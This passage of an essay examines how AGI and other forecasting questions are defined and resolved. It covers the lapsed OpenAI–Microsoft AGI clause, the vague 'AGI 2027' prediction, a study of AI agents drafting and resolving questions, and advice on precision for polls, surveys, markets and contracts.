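Few definitions of AGI have had as much money depending on them as the one in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces it from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies". Even the reported $100 billion profit test mentioned earlier was open to dispute, because it depended on whether OpenAI had systems that could generate those profits.

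When OpenAI and Microsoft added the expert panel in October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. According to Willison, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed.

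OpenAI could free itself from some obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose if it did. The panel addressed this conflict of interest, but under the published process it checked a declaration after OpenAI made one, so OpenAI still controlled when the experts would be asked. An outsider forecasting when Microsoft's exclusivity would end had to estimate how likely OpenAI was to build a qualifying system, declare it AGI, and get the panel's agreement. If the chances of these steps were 40%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened, the combined chance would be 14%.

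The arrangement lasted about six months. Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or a panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge read the change the same way. This seems right, though the announcement is a summary and the contract isn't public.

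The companies replaced a disputed concept with two dates and a sum of money. A date is a poor proxy for AGI, but both sides can plan around it without arguing about what a machine can do. Because of this change, people could treat it as marketing when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have started a process that could end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

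### "AGI 2027"

At the other extreme, the AGI prediction mentioned earlier from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) does not define AGI. Its full text is "AGI 2027."

Under the grading rules of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* (2026), every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. This one has no threshold, and its event could be any of the eight in the earlier table of definitions. Its deadline is also unclear, because the report came out on 8 October and its predictions cover the following twelve months, but this one is about 2027. If the next edition appears at the same time of year, Air Street Capital will have to grade the prediction with almost three months of 2027 left. The same list includes a more specific forecast, that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research "on equal time and compute".

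The authors grade their own predictions as hits, partials or misses. A partial means the prediction got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event was smaller than predicted. The prediction "AGI 2027" has no such condition. A month before the report came out, the head of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, so a generous grader could already call the prediction a hit, but a grader who had full automation of labour in mind would almost certainly call it a miss.

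Past grades suggest that vague wording causes trouble. A 2025 prediction that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery got a partial because people didn't broadly agree on how significant the discoveries were. Five of that year's ten predictions were partials, compared with eight of the 59 from earlier years. The authors promise never to edit the original wording, but according to a note on their scorecard, the 2024 report broadened a prediction about buying a chip company to "acquires or builds", and it counted as a hit. They do publish a reason for each grade, and they warn readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

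A two-word prediction takes almost no effort to write and may have almost no value as a way to start an argument. It could be made usable in perhaps an hour by adopting LEAP's definition, setting 30 September 2027 as the deadline and naming three outsiders to judge it.

### AI systems that write and resolve questions

AI can now do much of the drafting and resolving of forecasting questions, at least those about the news. In the January 2026 study by Bosse and colleagues, AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, searched the web, and wrote 14,073 draft questions. Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

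Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro later resolved the questions. When they disagreed, which happened on 131 of them, a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. A human forecaster checked 100 of the results:

| | Found in the sample of 100 | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question needed annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |
| AI resolution was wrong | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |

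The first interval includes Metaculus' 8%, so the study doesn't show that the machine-written questions were better. Those questions were also all about events within about three months, and a question about 2050 has far more time to go wrong.

Two of the four errors were questions that should have been annulled but received an answer. The Gemini agents alone wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, and the whole system annulled only five, although the estimated rate implies about 58. An AI resolver that rarely annuls questions may hide bad ones. One question depended on whether a US government department had listed certain grants during a particular period. Gemini checked the current page and its "last updated" date, whereas Opus, with some prompts, found archived copies from the right weeks.

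Agents, like members of a human panel, are more useful together if they work differently, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the agent given different instructions on 100 or more.

Unfiltered questions can be much worse. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes questions that four chatbots drafted about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT's questions tended to be about action by the United Nations, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's depended on exact casualty figures being available. Claude's included a 50% threshold for sanctions but no way to measure them, and some of Grok's could be resolved only long after the fighting had ended.

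Adler leads the team that writes questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment, so he has an interest in the result. He also gives examples instead of an error rate. But his account fits the study, which discarded most of its drafts. Both used models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

Automation helps most when there are many questions. Even with AI help, the human checker took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully, so the full set would take about 325 hours. Thirteen minutes is little time to spend on a single important question. If a human check removed the whole 4.9% error rate, it would be justified whenever a usable answer was worth more than about four and a half hours of work.

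AI also reduces the time a precise question takes. If it cut drafting time by three-quarters in the translator example, the panel version would take 38 hours and the precise one 55. The precise question would then be the best choice once the answer was worth 340 hours, instead of 520. Forecasters' reading accounts for 50 of the 55 hours, and that time would nearly disappear if the forecasters were AI systems too.

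Mismatch is harder to remove through automation. The study's checks covered whether a question was good, clear and resolvable, but there was no asker, so the agents couldn't compare the question with an asker's purpose. An AI system could still help by listing ways a question might resolve yes when the event hasn't happened, or no when it has, but the person who wants the answer has to say which of those would matter.

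### Choosing for a poll, a survey, a market or a contract

Whatever the question is for, the first steps are the same:

1. Write down what you would do differently after a yes and after a no. If you would do the same thing either way, a loose question is good enough.
2. Estimate how many hours a usable answer is worth and how many people will have to read the question.
3. Draft exact criteria and list the plausible ways in which they could give the wrong answer. Estimate their total probability.
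4. If you can't make that probability lower than the chance that a panel would fail, use a panel. Otherwise, compare the total costs.

A **quick poll** needs only one sentence, and perhaps a second to rule out the most common misunderstanding. Nobody needs to resolve it. The pollster should ask a few respondents what they thought the main term meant, and publish the exact wording with the result. If respondents describe different events, the pollster should report the poll as a measure of mood instead of a forecast.

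A **repeated survey** justifies much more precision, because the author drafts the question once and returning forecasters read it faster. If the translator survey runs ten times, and people need 30 minutes for the precise wording the first time but six minutes after that, the precise version takes 160 hours in total. That is 16 hours per survey, compared with about five for the loose version. The precise version is worth using once each usable answer is worth about 55 hours, compared with 320 for a single survey. Keeping the wording fixed matters because a change in the forecast may otherwise only reflect a change in the question. If a revision is unavoidable, giving the old and new versions to random halves of the respondents at least once shows how much the wording affects the forecast. If a panel vote settles the answer, it helps to ask for each person's own probability as well.

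In a **prediction market**, traders have money at stake and will study the rules for loopholes, so the criteria should be exact. A named arbiter who doesn't trade in the market should handle whatever the rules don't cover, under a published principle such as "follow the stated purpose". If the arbiter's judgment matters a lot, they should rule on several imaginary cases before trading opens, so that traders can see how they think. The question writer should avoid outcomes that a trader could cheaply change. Gil cites a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, where deleted tweets reduced the count. During a live stream, somebody paid Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he would delete some tweets. He did, and several people made over $10,000.

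A **contract or law** needs the most care, because the people it binds can't simply annul the question. It should use dates, sums of money or specific abilities wherever these are enough. If an obligation has to depend on AGI, the definition should be public, either side should be able to ask for a ruling, and the decision should go to people whom neither side controls. The contract or law should also set a deadline for the ruling and specify what happens if none comes. For example, existing obligations could continue for another year while a replacement panel decides.
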